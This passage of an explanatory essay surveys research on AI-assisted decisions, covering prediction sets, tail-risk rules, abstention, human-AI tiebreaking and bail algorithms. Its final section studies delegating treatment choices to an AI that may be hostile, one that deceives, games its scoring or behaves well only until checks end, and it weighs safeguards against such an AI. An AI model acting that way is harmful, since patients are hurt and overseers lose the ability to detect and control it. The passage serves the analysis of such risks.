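Testing scored higher under the 95% rule for the first patient only because discharging a patient with an infection was worth 2. If it were worth 7, discharge would score 7 and testing 6, so the rule would recommend discharge even though 3% of patients like this one have an embolism. As with the imaginary hospital's program, value at risk doesn't reflect how bad the excluded outcomes are.

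CVaR, the average over a chosen worst share of cases, does count them. For discharge, the worst 5% consists of the 3% with an embolism and another 2% with an infection:

(0.03 × −100 + 0.02 × 2) / 0.05 = −59.2

For testing, the same calculation gives 5.4. But CVaR needs the probabilities, which a set doesn't provide.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, found a rule that counts the excluded outcomes and still needs only a set. It assumes that the true condition falls outside the set as often as the guarantee allows, and that it is then the worst one possible. If α is the allowed share of misses, such as 5%, an action's lowest possible average value is:

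worst value inside − α × (worst value inside − worst value outside)

The second part applies only when the worst value outside the set is lower than the worst value inside.

| Rule | Discharge | Further testing |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case in the 95% set | 2 | 6 |
| Worst case in the 90% set | 10 | 6 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −59.2 | 5.4 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −28.6 | 5.7 |
| Wang and Dobriban's rule, 95% set | −3.1 | 5.95 |
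| Wang and Dobriban's rule, 90% set | −1.0 | 5.9 |

Wang and Dobriban compared their method with RAC on the same X-rays. With values equivalent to the original ones, the two methods had similar worst-case results, but the new one made fewer critical mistakes. The researchers then multiplied the penalty for severe mistakes by ten. As they allowed more misses, RAC's losses rose sharply, while the new method's losses stayed stable and it made almost no critical mistakes.

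Wang and Dobriban's rule is too cautious with patients who are almost certainly well. Suppose the model gives a patient a one in 10,000 chance of an embolism and puts the remaining probability on a benign cause. Discharge is worth about 9.99 on average. But with 95% coverage, the rule allows for a 5% chance of an embolism, so it values discharge at 4.5 and recommends tests. In this example, it would never recommend discharge unless the hospital required coverage above about 96.3%.

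A designer who wants to limit tail losses must also decide whether to measure loss by the outcome or by regret, the gap between the chosen option and the best one available. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) trains a prediction model by giving extra weight to cases in which its advice led to high regret. This substantially reduced the worst regrets when some options had much heavier tails than others, and it adds no calculation when the user needs an answer. But an example in the paper shows that limiting the worst regrets can lead to a different choice from limiting the worst outcomes. One route always takes 30 minutes, while another takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and 5 minutes otherwise. The first is better on the worst 10% of travel times (30 minutes against 40), but the second is better on the worst 10% of regrets (10 minutes against 25),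 even though it is slower on average. An ambulance dispatcher who needs to avoid long journeys should choose the first.

### Guarantees for each action and each disease

A set of possible conditions that includes the true one for 95% of all patients may include it much less often for those who receive a particular recommendation. Suppose a program recommends testing for 900 patients and surgery for 100. Its sets leave out the true condition for 9 of the first group and 41 of the second. That is 50 misses in 1,000 patients, which meets the 95% target, but the sets include the true condition for only 59% of the surgery group.

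Zhu and colleagues' method requires 95% coverage among the patients who receive each recommendation. RAC puts a single weight on coverage, while this method uses a separate weight for each action. For each past patient, it finds the lowest weight at which the patient's set includes their true condition. It then sets each action's weight high enough that the sets include the true condition for 95% of the patients who would receive that action. Changing a weight also changes who receives the action, so the algorithm has to adjust all the weights together.

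On the X-rays, this was the only method tested that reached the target for every action. It also made fewer critical errors than RAC, while the average number of conditions in a set rose only from 3.25 to 3.37. It recommended quarantine for 2.72% of patients, and the other methods never did. The value it could guarantee was slightly lower than RAC's. The method works only for a fixed list of actions, and it still does not account for how bad the excluded outcomes are. Zhu and colleagues leave a version based on CVaR to future work.

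A guarantee for each action also does not protect patients with a particular disease. If 3% of the patients in every group have an embolism, the sets can leave it out every time and still be right for 97%. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) therefore counts harmful recommendations only among patients with a severe condition, and adds a penalty for such recommendations to Wang and Dobriban's method. On the X-rays, the share of severely ill patients for whom the program recommended no action fell from 4.68% to 0.54%. The average loss, on the researchers' scale, rose from 0.39 to 1.18, compared with 2.94 for always choosing the safest action.

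Li and Yu then used separate cases to check whether they could guarantee a low rate of harmful recommendations. They could guarantee a rate below 5% for the X-rays and for a collection of skin images as a whole, but not for squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer that was rare in that collection. The program made no harmful recommendations in the 42 squamous cell carcinoma cases. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, and a correction for having tested many versions of the program raised that limit to 21.6%. They would have needed 1,233 severe cases without an error to guarantee a rate below 1% on the X-rays, but they had 366.

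### A recommendation with a limit on its loss

A hospital manager or regulator may not want a set. In *Certified Decisions*, Andrews and Chen (2025) propose that an analyst give each recommendation a limit on the loss, guaranteed to hold at least 95% of the time. They call the recommendation and its limit a certified decision. They also prove that no such limit is better than the one an analyst can get by choosing the recommendation with the smallest worst-case loss over a suitable confidence set, a result close to Kiyani and colleagues'.

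The user needs to know only the loss from a safe alternative, C. The rule is to accept the recommendation if its limit is no higher than C and otherwise take the alternative. If losses run from 0 to 1, the user's average loss is at most:

C + α(1 − C)

The user can do worse than with the alternative only when a limit fails. This happens with probability at most α, and the extra loss is then at most 1 − C, where C is the loss from the alternative. If C is 0.2 and the guarantee is 95%, the average loss is at most 0.24.

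A 95% guarantee is much less reassuring when the worst loss is a disaster. Suppose a death counts as a loss of 1 and a round of further tests as 0.001. The guarantee then allows an average loss of about 0.051, or 51 times the loss from testing everyone. To keep the extra loss no larger than the loss from the tests, the hospital would need a guarantee of about 99.9%. For losses with no upper bound, Andrews and Chen offer another kind of certificate, under which the actual loss divided by the stated limit averages no more than 1. A loss of at least 100 times the limit can then happen at most 1% of the time.

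The 95% guarantee also applies to all the recommendations the analyst might make, taken together, including those the user rejects. If a user accepts one recommendation in ten, the limit could fail for up to half of the accepted recommendations and still hold for 95% of all recommendations.

A maker could attach such limits to its program's advice without revealing how the program works, but buyers would still have to trust the maker's statistics. Andrews and Chen suggest a test of good faith, in which the analyst charges 0.05 units for insurance that pays 1 unit whenever a loss exceeds its limit. If losses exceeded their limits more than 5% of the time, the analyst would lose money on average.

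Andrews and Chen's applications show how a certificate can change with the assumptions behind it. One is a programme that helped low-income families in the Seattle area move to neighbourhoods where children tend to earn more as adults. If the families spread evenly over all the recommended neighbourhoods, Andrews and Chen can certify an average gain of 4 percentile ranks in income. But in the experiment, families settled in about 35% of those neighbourhoods. If those were the worst 35%, Andrews and Chen cannot certify any gain.

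The other application is choosing among language models using public ratings. After allowing for price, the open model GLM 5.3 had a higher estimated score than Mimo 2.5, but its estimate was much less certain. Methods that chose the model with the best guarantee picked Mimo 2.5.

### Whether prediction sets help people

The theory assumes that the user has no information beyond the set and always applies the worst-case rule. But doctors have often examined the patient and may use a set in other ways.

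Some experiments have found that prediction sets help users. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), participants labeled items, and those given conformal sets were more accurate than those given fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. Conformal sets vary in length with the difficulty of the case, so a short set indicates fairly high model confidence.

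The benefit depends on the task. In a 2024 image-labelling experiment, Dongping Zhang and colleagues found that sets helped most with images unlike those the model had trained on, especially when the sets were short. On easy images, people with sets did no better than people who saw the model's top answer or its top few answers, and sometimes did worse.

People may also reject a set when they shouldn't. In 2024, Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez published an image-labelling experiment with 2,751 participants. Participants who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could also choose an answer outside it. This result doesn't justify hospitals stopping doctors from looking beyond the set, because all labelling errors counted equally in the experiment, whereas a medical set may omit a dangerous condition such as an embolism.

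Medical studies often measure the sets without testing how doctors use them. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) reports that in four cancer-classification tasks, the set contained the right answer in 79.7% of the cases where the model's first choice was wrong. For one breast cancer patient, the set's three entries disagreed about HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, which indicated that the doctor should order another test. But a high percentage is easy to reach with long sets, and a set of every possible answer would reach 100%. Li and Yu's sets for skin images contained 6.2 of the 8 possible diagnoses on average. A dermatologist would learn little from reading such a set, though a program can still use it to work out a cautious action.

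Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that it is still unclear how useful prediction sets are to people, because coverage has no simple relation to what people want from a decision. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) makes a similar point, that people rarely want a prediction for its own sake and usually want to control how its errors affect what they do. The labelling experiments don't settle how useful sets are for decisions, because they scored participants on accuracy. A closer test would give doctors a set, a recommended action or both, in cases where some mistakes would do much more harm than others.

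### When new patients differ from past ones

All the conformal guarantees here depend on new cases resembling the past ones. Suppose 3% of a hospital's patients have an embolism, and the hospital's sets always leave out embolism but are otherwise right. The sets then contain the true condition 97% of the time. If a specialist clinic uses the same program and 12% of its patients have an embolism, the figure falls to 88%. The program's output would not show the change, so the clinic's doctors would still believe their sets contained the true condition 95% of the time.

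The clinic can recalibrate with its own cases if it has enough of them. Li and Yu tried this after moving a program that looks for diabetic eye disease from one collection of photographs to another. The program made no harmful recommendations among the 65 severe cases they used to check it, but after the correction for multiple tests, the true rate could still have been as high as 13.2%. A clinic that knows how its patients differ from the original ones can also give more weight to past cases that resemble its own, but this doesn't help with a kind of patient missing from the old data.

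Treatment decisions raise a further problem because the treatment can change the outcome. Further testing doesn't affect whether a patient has an embolism, so the hospital can score the model on every past patient whose condition it knows. A drug, however, may affect recovery, and the records show only what happened under the treatment each patient received. If doctors gave the drug mainly to healthier people, past results will make it look safer than it is. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) covers prediction sets for such decisions.

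Doctors can also invalidate the guarantee by choosing when to use the program. If a hospital calibrates it on all patients but doctors open it only for difficult ones, the sets they see will probably be wrong more than 5% of the time. The hospital should calibrate on the cases for which doctors actually open the program, and recalibrate when those kinds of cases change.

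## Withholding advice and limiting what the AI may decide

When a prediction set is too long to help a doctor, the program might do better to give no advice, which designers call abstention. Withholding doubtful advice should improve the average quality of the advice that remains, but users benefit only if they keep accepting it.

### How people respond to silence

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw a message from an AI, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

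The AI advised one group on every decision. For the other group, it showed only "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random from the third through the sixth. The instructions had told this second group that the AI would give advice when its input would be useful. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended that both groups switch to a good option they had not chosen, so the share of these recommendations they accepted is reliance as defined earlier.

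| | AI always advised | AI sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Silence had a significantly more positive effect on the "experts", the people who rated their own financial skills highest, than on the others. The fall among the others could be due to chance. Across all 455 people the two changes cancel out almost exactly, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that silence made no difference. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded.

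Withholding advice some of the time seems to have kept the experts from relying less on the AI over time. When experts had first chosen a bad option, they accepted 57% of recommendations early on and 41% later if the AI always gave advice, compared with 61% and then 67% if it sometimes withheld advice. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of checking each recommendation against one's own judgment. Experts whose AI sometimes withheld advice reported less effort than those whose AI always advised (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale), but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The AI that always advised may also have annoyed the experts, because on two of the middle decisions it recommended one of two good options even to people who had already chosen the other. The researchers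 found no sign that experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice, but that group was so small that they could easily have missed an effect.

The experiment used only correct advice and withheld it at random, so it doesn't measure the benefit of withholding bad advice. An invented example combines the two effects. A person and a program disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the program is right on 70. If the program withholds its advice on 20 cases where it would be right only 8 times, it is right on 62 of the remaining 80. The table shows how many of the 100 cases the person gets right if they accept good and bad advice equally often.

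| | Program always advises | Sometimes silent, same acceptance | Sometimes silent, acceptance as in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 45 | 47 | 53 |
| Everyone else | 59 | 62 | 60 |

Experts gain mostly because they accept more of the remaining advice, while everyone else accepts less of it, which cancels most of their benefit. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest giving confident users a program that abstains and other users one that always gives advice. That seems premature, because the drop in acceptance among other users is uncertain, and in this example they still do slightly better with abstention.

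Abstention protects users only from errors that the program can predict. If the imaginary hospital's program could not detect its own rare fault, it would withhold advice on blurry scans but still give confident advice on the scan that leads to the 1,000-unit loss.

### Separate judgments and a tiebreaker

A hospital can also keep the AI's answer from influencing anyone. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree:

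1. A human and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second human judges the case independently and settles it.

They simulated the procedure with ten existing datasets, which contain more than 41,000 judgments of items such as skin lesions, colonoscopy clips and faked videos. For each case, they tried every pair of people who had judged it without AI and compared the results with those of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The overall difference was 4.45 points (95% interval, 3.7 to 5.3).

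The extra accuracy requires more human work. The tree needed a second human in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and about 34% on average. That is roughly eight extra human judgments for each extra right answer. A screening programme in which two radiologists already read every scan would save work by switching to the tree.

The gain comes from how the tree settles disagreements. On average, the first human and the AI disagreed on about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in 21 of these and the human in 13. The table applies the average rates that Berger and colleagues report, and adds a rule of always following the AI.

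| Who settles the disagreement | Right answers when the AI was right (21 cases) | Right answers when the human was right (13 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first human, after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second human, judging separately | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Nobody: the AI's answer stands | 21 | 0 | 21 |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answers, rejecting about two thirds of the AI's corrections. The second humans agreed with the AI far more often when it was right, but they also often made the same mistake as the AI when it was wrong.

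The last row weakens the case for the tree, because on these averages, always following the AI would have done just as well without a second human. Berger and colleagues assume that law and ethics require a human to make the final decision, and the tree is a good way to meet that requirement where it applies. A hospital without that requirement should first check whether its tiebreakers improve decisions. The averages also hide large differences in the AI's accuracy, which ranged from 52% on news headlines to 87% on fake hotel reviews.

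The hotel reviews show how the tree can lose its advantage. If humans are right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is:

ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

The formula's terms cover the cases where the first human and the AI are both right, where only the human is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two, the second human must also be right. People judging hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, so the formula gives an accuracy of 69%, far below the AI's 87%. Accuracy falls because a second human who is nearly guessing rejects about half of the AI's corrections.

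Even so, the tree was 6.7 points more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answers. But when people also saw the AI's accuracy, they beat the tree by 6 points. Showing people the AI's accuracy therefore raised their own by nearly 13 points, because the AI was much better than they were and they had been rejecting too much of its advice.

The tree's performance also depends on who breaks the tie. It did 1 to 3 points worse than ordinary advice when the second human came from the least accurate third of participants, and 6 to 17 points better when that person came from the most accurate third. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior doctors for this role, since they would see only the disputed cases.

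Someone concerned about tail losses has another reason to be careful with the tree, which was 10 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right but 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the tree is better overall if all mistakes are equally harmful. It would be worse if mistakes on the cases the AI got wrong were more than about three times as harmful as the others. The tree also can't catch mistakes that the first human and the AI share, and would have accepted all 1,126 that the endoscopists shared with their tool. A hospital could send a second reader some of the cases where the first reader and the AI agreed, starting with those where a miss would be most dangerous.

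Nobody in these datasets worked as a tiebreaker. A real tiebreaker would know that every case had caused a disagreement, and might take more care or try to guess the AI's answer.

### Following an algorithm only if it wins in the worst case

An organisation deciding when an algorithm should overrule a human needs to know which of them is right more often. Past records may not show this, because the human's decision can determine which outcomes are observed. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in an experiment at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

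After an arrest, the judge either releases the person on a promise to return or requires cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation, and published interim results for 1,891 cases.

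The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge did not see it and 76% when the judge did. But seeing it made no detectable difference to the share of wrong decisions. A decision counted as wrong if the judge released someone who then offended or missed court, or set cash bail for someone who would have done neither. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but the researchers could still compare cases with and without the recommendation shown. Because cases were randomly assigned, each group had about the same share of people who would neither offend nor miss court if released. If the judge released fewer of these people in one group, the judge must have set needless cash bail for more of them in that group.

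Deciding whether the court should follow the algorithm is harder. Suppose the algorithm recommends cash bail for 100 similar people. The judge releases 60 of them, and 20 of the 60 commit a new crime. Following the algorithm would have avoided those 20 errors but added 40 by imposing cash bail on the people who committed no new crime, so the court should stay with the judge's decisions.

If the algorithm recommends release for another 100 people and the judge sets cash bail for 15 of them, nobody knows what those 15 would have done if released. Following the algorithm might remove 15 errors or add 15. Ben-Michael and colleagues propose following the algorithm only where it would reduce the loss even under the least favourable assumption that fits the data. Under this rule, the court would again stay with the judge's decisions.

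The other half of the trial can sometimes settle the matter. Suppose the judge in that half released 95 of 100 similar people, and 90 of them behaved. Apart from chance, at least 90 of the first 100 would also have behaved if released. If only 80 of the 85 people released in the first group behaved, at least 10 of the 15 given cash bail would have behaved too. Following the algorithm would then remove at least 10 errors and add at most 5, so the court should follow it.

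In the real data, with new crimes as the outcome, the rule followed the algorithm only for people with high scores for both missing court and new crime, plus a warning of violence. The guaranteed improvement was only about 4 fewer wrong decisions in 1,000. The algorithm was generally harsher than the judge and would have imposed more needless cash bail. The researchers also varied how bad a needless cash bail was relative to a wrongful release, from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad, and the data never favoured replacing the judge with the algorithm. With violent crime as the outcome, the data favoured the judge whenever a needless cash bail was at least 35% as bad as a wrongful release.

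The worst-case rule favours the judge when outcomes are unknown. A court that already used the algorithm could apply the same reasoning to the 15 people whose behaviour nobody knows and refuse to bring back the judge. The imaginary hospital's first comparison favoured its doctors in the same way. Minimax regret would treat the judge and the algorithm alike and follow each in about half of such cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention minimax regret but leave it for later work.

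The rule can also adopt harsh recommendations more easily than lenient ones, because past records show how people behaved when released but not how those given cash bail would have behaved without it. A hospital would have the opposite difficulty with biopsies, which show whether a patient had cancer. Its records would be useful for testing advice to do fewer biopsies but poor for testing advice to do more.

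### Delegating to an AI whose aims are unknown

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) adds a worst case about the AI itself, whereas the worst case in the court trial concerned how people would have behaved. In its model, a treatment gains 1 unit for each patient it helps and loses 1 for each patient it harms. The designer knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which patients. The AI may be able to identify those patients, but it may also be trying to do the designer as much harm as possible, and the designer can't tell whether it is.

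The designer has two safeguards. One is to fix how many patients in each group get the treatment, which is easy to check, and let the AI choose only which patients get it. The other is to restrict the data the AI receives.

For example, a designer might let an AI with unrestricted data choose which patients to treat in two groups of 100. In the first group, 40 patients would benefit from treatment and 60 would be harmed. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody and gets a payoff of 0. If the AI may treat 40 patients, at best it picks the 40 who would benefit, and at worst it picks 40 who would be harmed. In the second group, 90 would benefit and 10 would be harmed. Without the AI, the designer treats everyone, which helps 90 and harms 10. If the AI may treat 90 patients, at worst it leaves out 10 who would benefit, and so helps 80 and harms 10.

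| Share who would benefit | Average result without delegating | Delegating, best case | Delegating, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The fixed rate matters most in the second group. Without it, a hostile AI could treat only the 10 patients who would be harmed, which would lower the result from 0.7 to −0.1.

In both groups, the possible gain from delegating equals the possible loss (0.4 each way in the first and 0.1 in the second). A designer who weighs the best and worst cases by Hurwicz's rule would therefore delegate both groups if the worst case has less than half the weight and neither if it has more, so there is no reason yet to favour the group with near-even odds.

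That preference appears once the designer restricts the data. Suppose the data can identify some patients in the 40% group who are certain to benefit, but no set of patients of whom fewer than a third would benefit. The designer also cuts the number treated to 10. At best, all 10 benefit and the result is 0.1. At worst, only a third do and the result is −0.033, so the possible gain is now three times the possible loss.

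Tighter restrictions improve this ratio further but leave the AI fewer decisions. At the limit, a hostile AI could not use the data to find patients to harm, so it could do no worse than choose at random. Treating a random patient from the 40% group loses 0.2 on average, and treating one who is certain to benefit gains 1, so the ratio can approach 5 to 1.

In the 90% group, the AI's task is to choose whom to leave untreated. Leaving out a patient who would be harmed gains 1, but leaving out a random patient loses 0.8 on average, because most would benefit. The possible gain is therefore at most 1.25 times the expected loss from a random choice. A designer should delegate decisions about the 40% group if they give the worst case a weight below about 0.83, and decisions about the 90% group only if that weight is below about 0.56. At a weight of two thirds, for example, they would delegate only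 the 40% group. If exactly half the patients in a group would benefit, a random choice would lose nothing on average, and even a very cautious designer could delegate.

A cautious hospital would delegate groups with a near-even chance of benefit only when the benefit and the harm are equally large. In the stroke example, the drug can do far more harm than good, so the hospital would delegate groups whose chance of benefit is close to 95%, the point at which the expected benefit and harm balance.

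Restricting the data may be hard in practice. The hospital has to know that no combination of the permitted data could single out patients who would be harmed, yet it uses the AI partly because it doesn't know what the data can reveal. Fudenberg and Liang let the designer choose the limits freely and leave open how to derive them from real data.

### Whether to plan for a hostile AI

The model's worst case is an AI that identifies exactly which patients the treatment would harm and deliberately selects them. Most faults are not like this. A useless program that picked 40 patients at random from the 40% group would help 16 and harm 24, for a result of −0.08 instead of −0.4. Picking 90 at random from the 90% group would give 0.72. Both results are 0.08 below what the designer gets without the AI.

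The possible gain is 0.4 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, so the ratios of gain to that loss are again 5 to 1 and 1.25 to 1, this time with unrestricted data. A designer who fears a useless AI should therefore still prefer groups with near-even odds, but has no reason to restrict the data, because restricting it would only remove information that a good AI could use.

Real systems can fall between useless and hostile. A program trained to predict something easier to measure than benefit, such as the cost of care, may consistently favour the wrong patients. Fudenberg and Liang also cite AI systems that deceived people or exploited flaws in how developers scored them. Such systems can pursue a goal their designers didn't intend, but maximising a score is different from maximising harm to patients. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned systems to future work. The fully hostile case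 fits network security better, because an intruder who took control of a tool that closes alerts would want it to close exactly those that should stay open.

The model also covers only a single decision, whereas a hospital can try the AI on a few patients first and watch the results. In the 40% group, if a hostile AI treated only patients who would be harmed, the first ten would all do badly. With random choices this would happen only 0.6% of the time, so the hospital would have good reason to stop. But the hospital could not use early results to detect an AI that behaved well until the checks ended. It would also learn less from them in the 90% group, where a hostile AI would help 80 of the 90 patients it treated and a useless one would help about 81.
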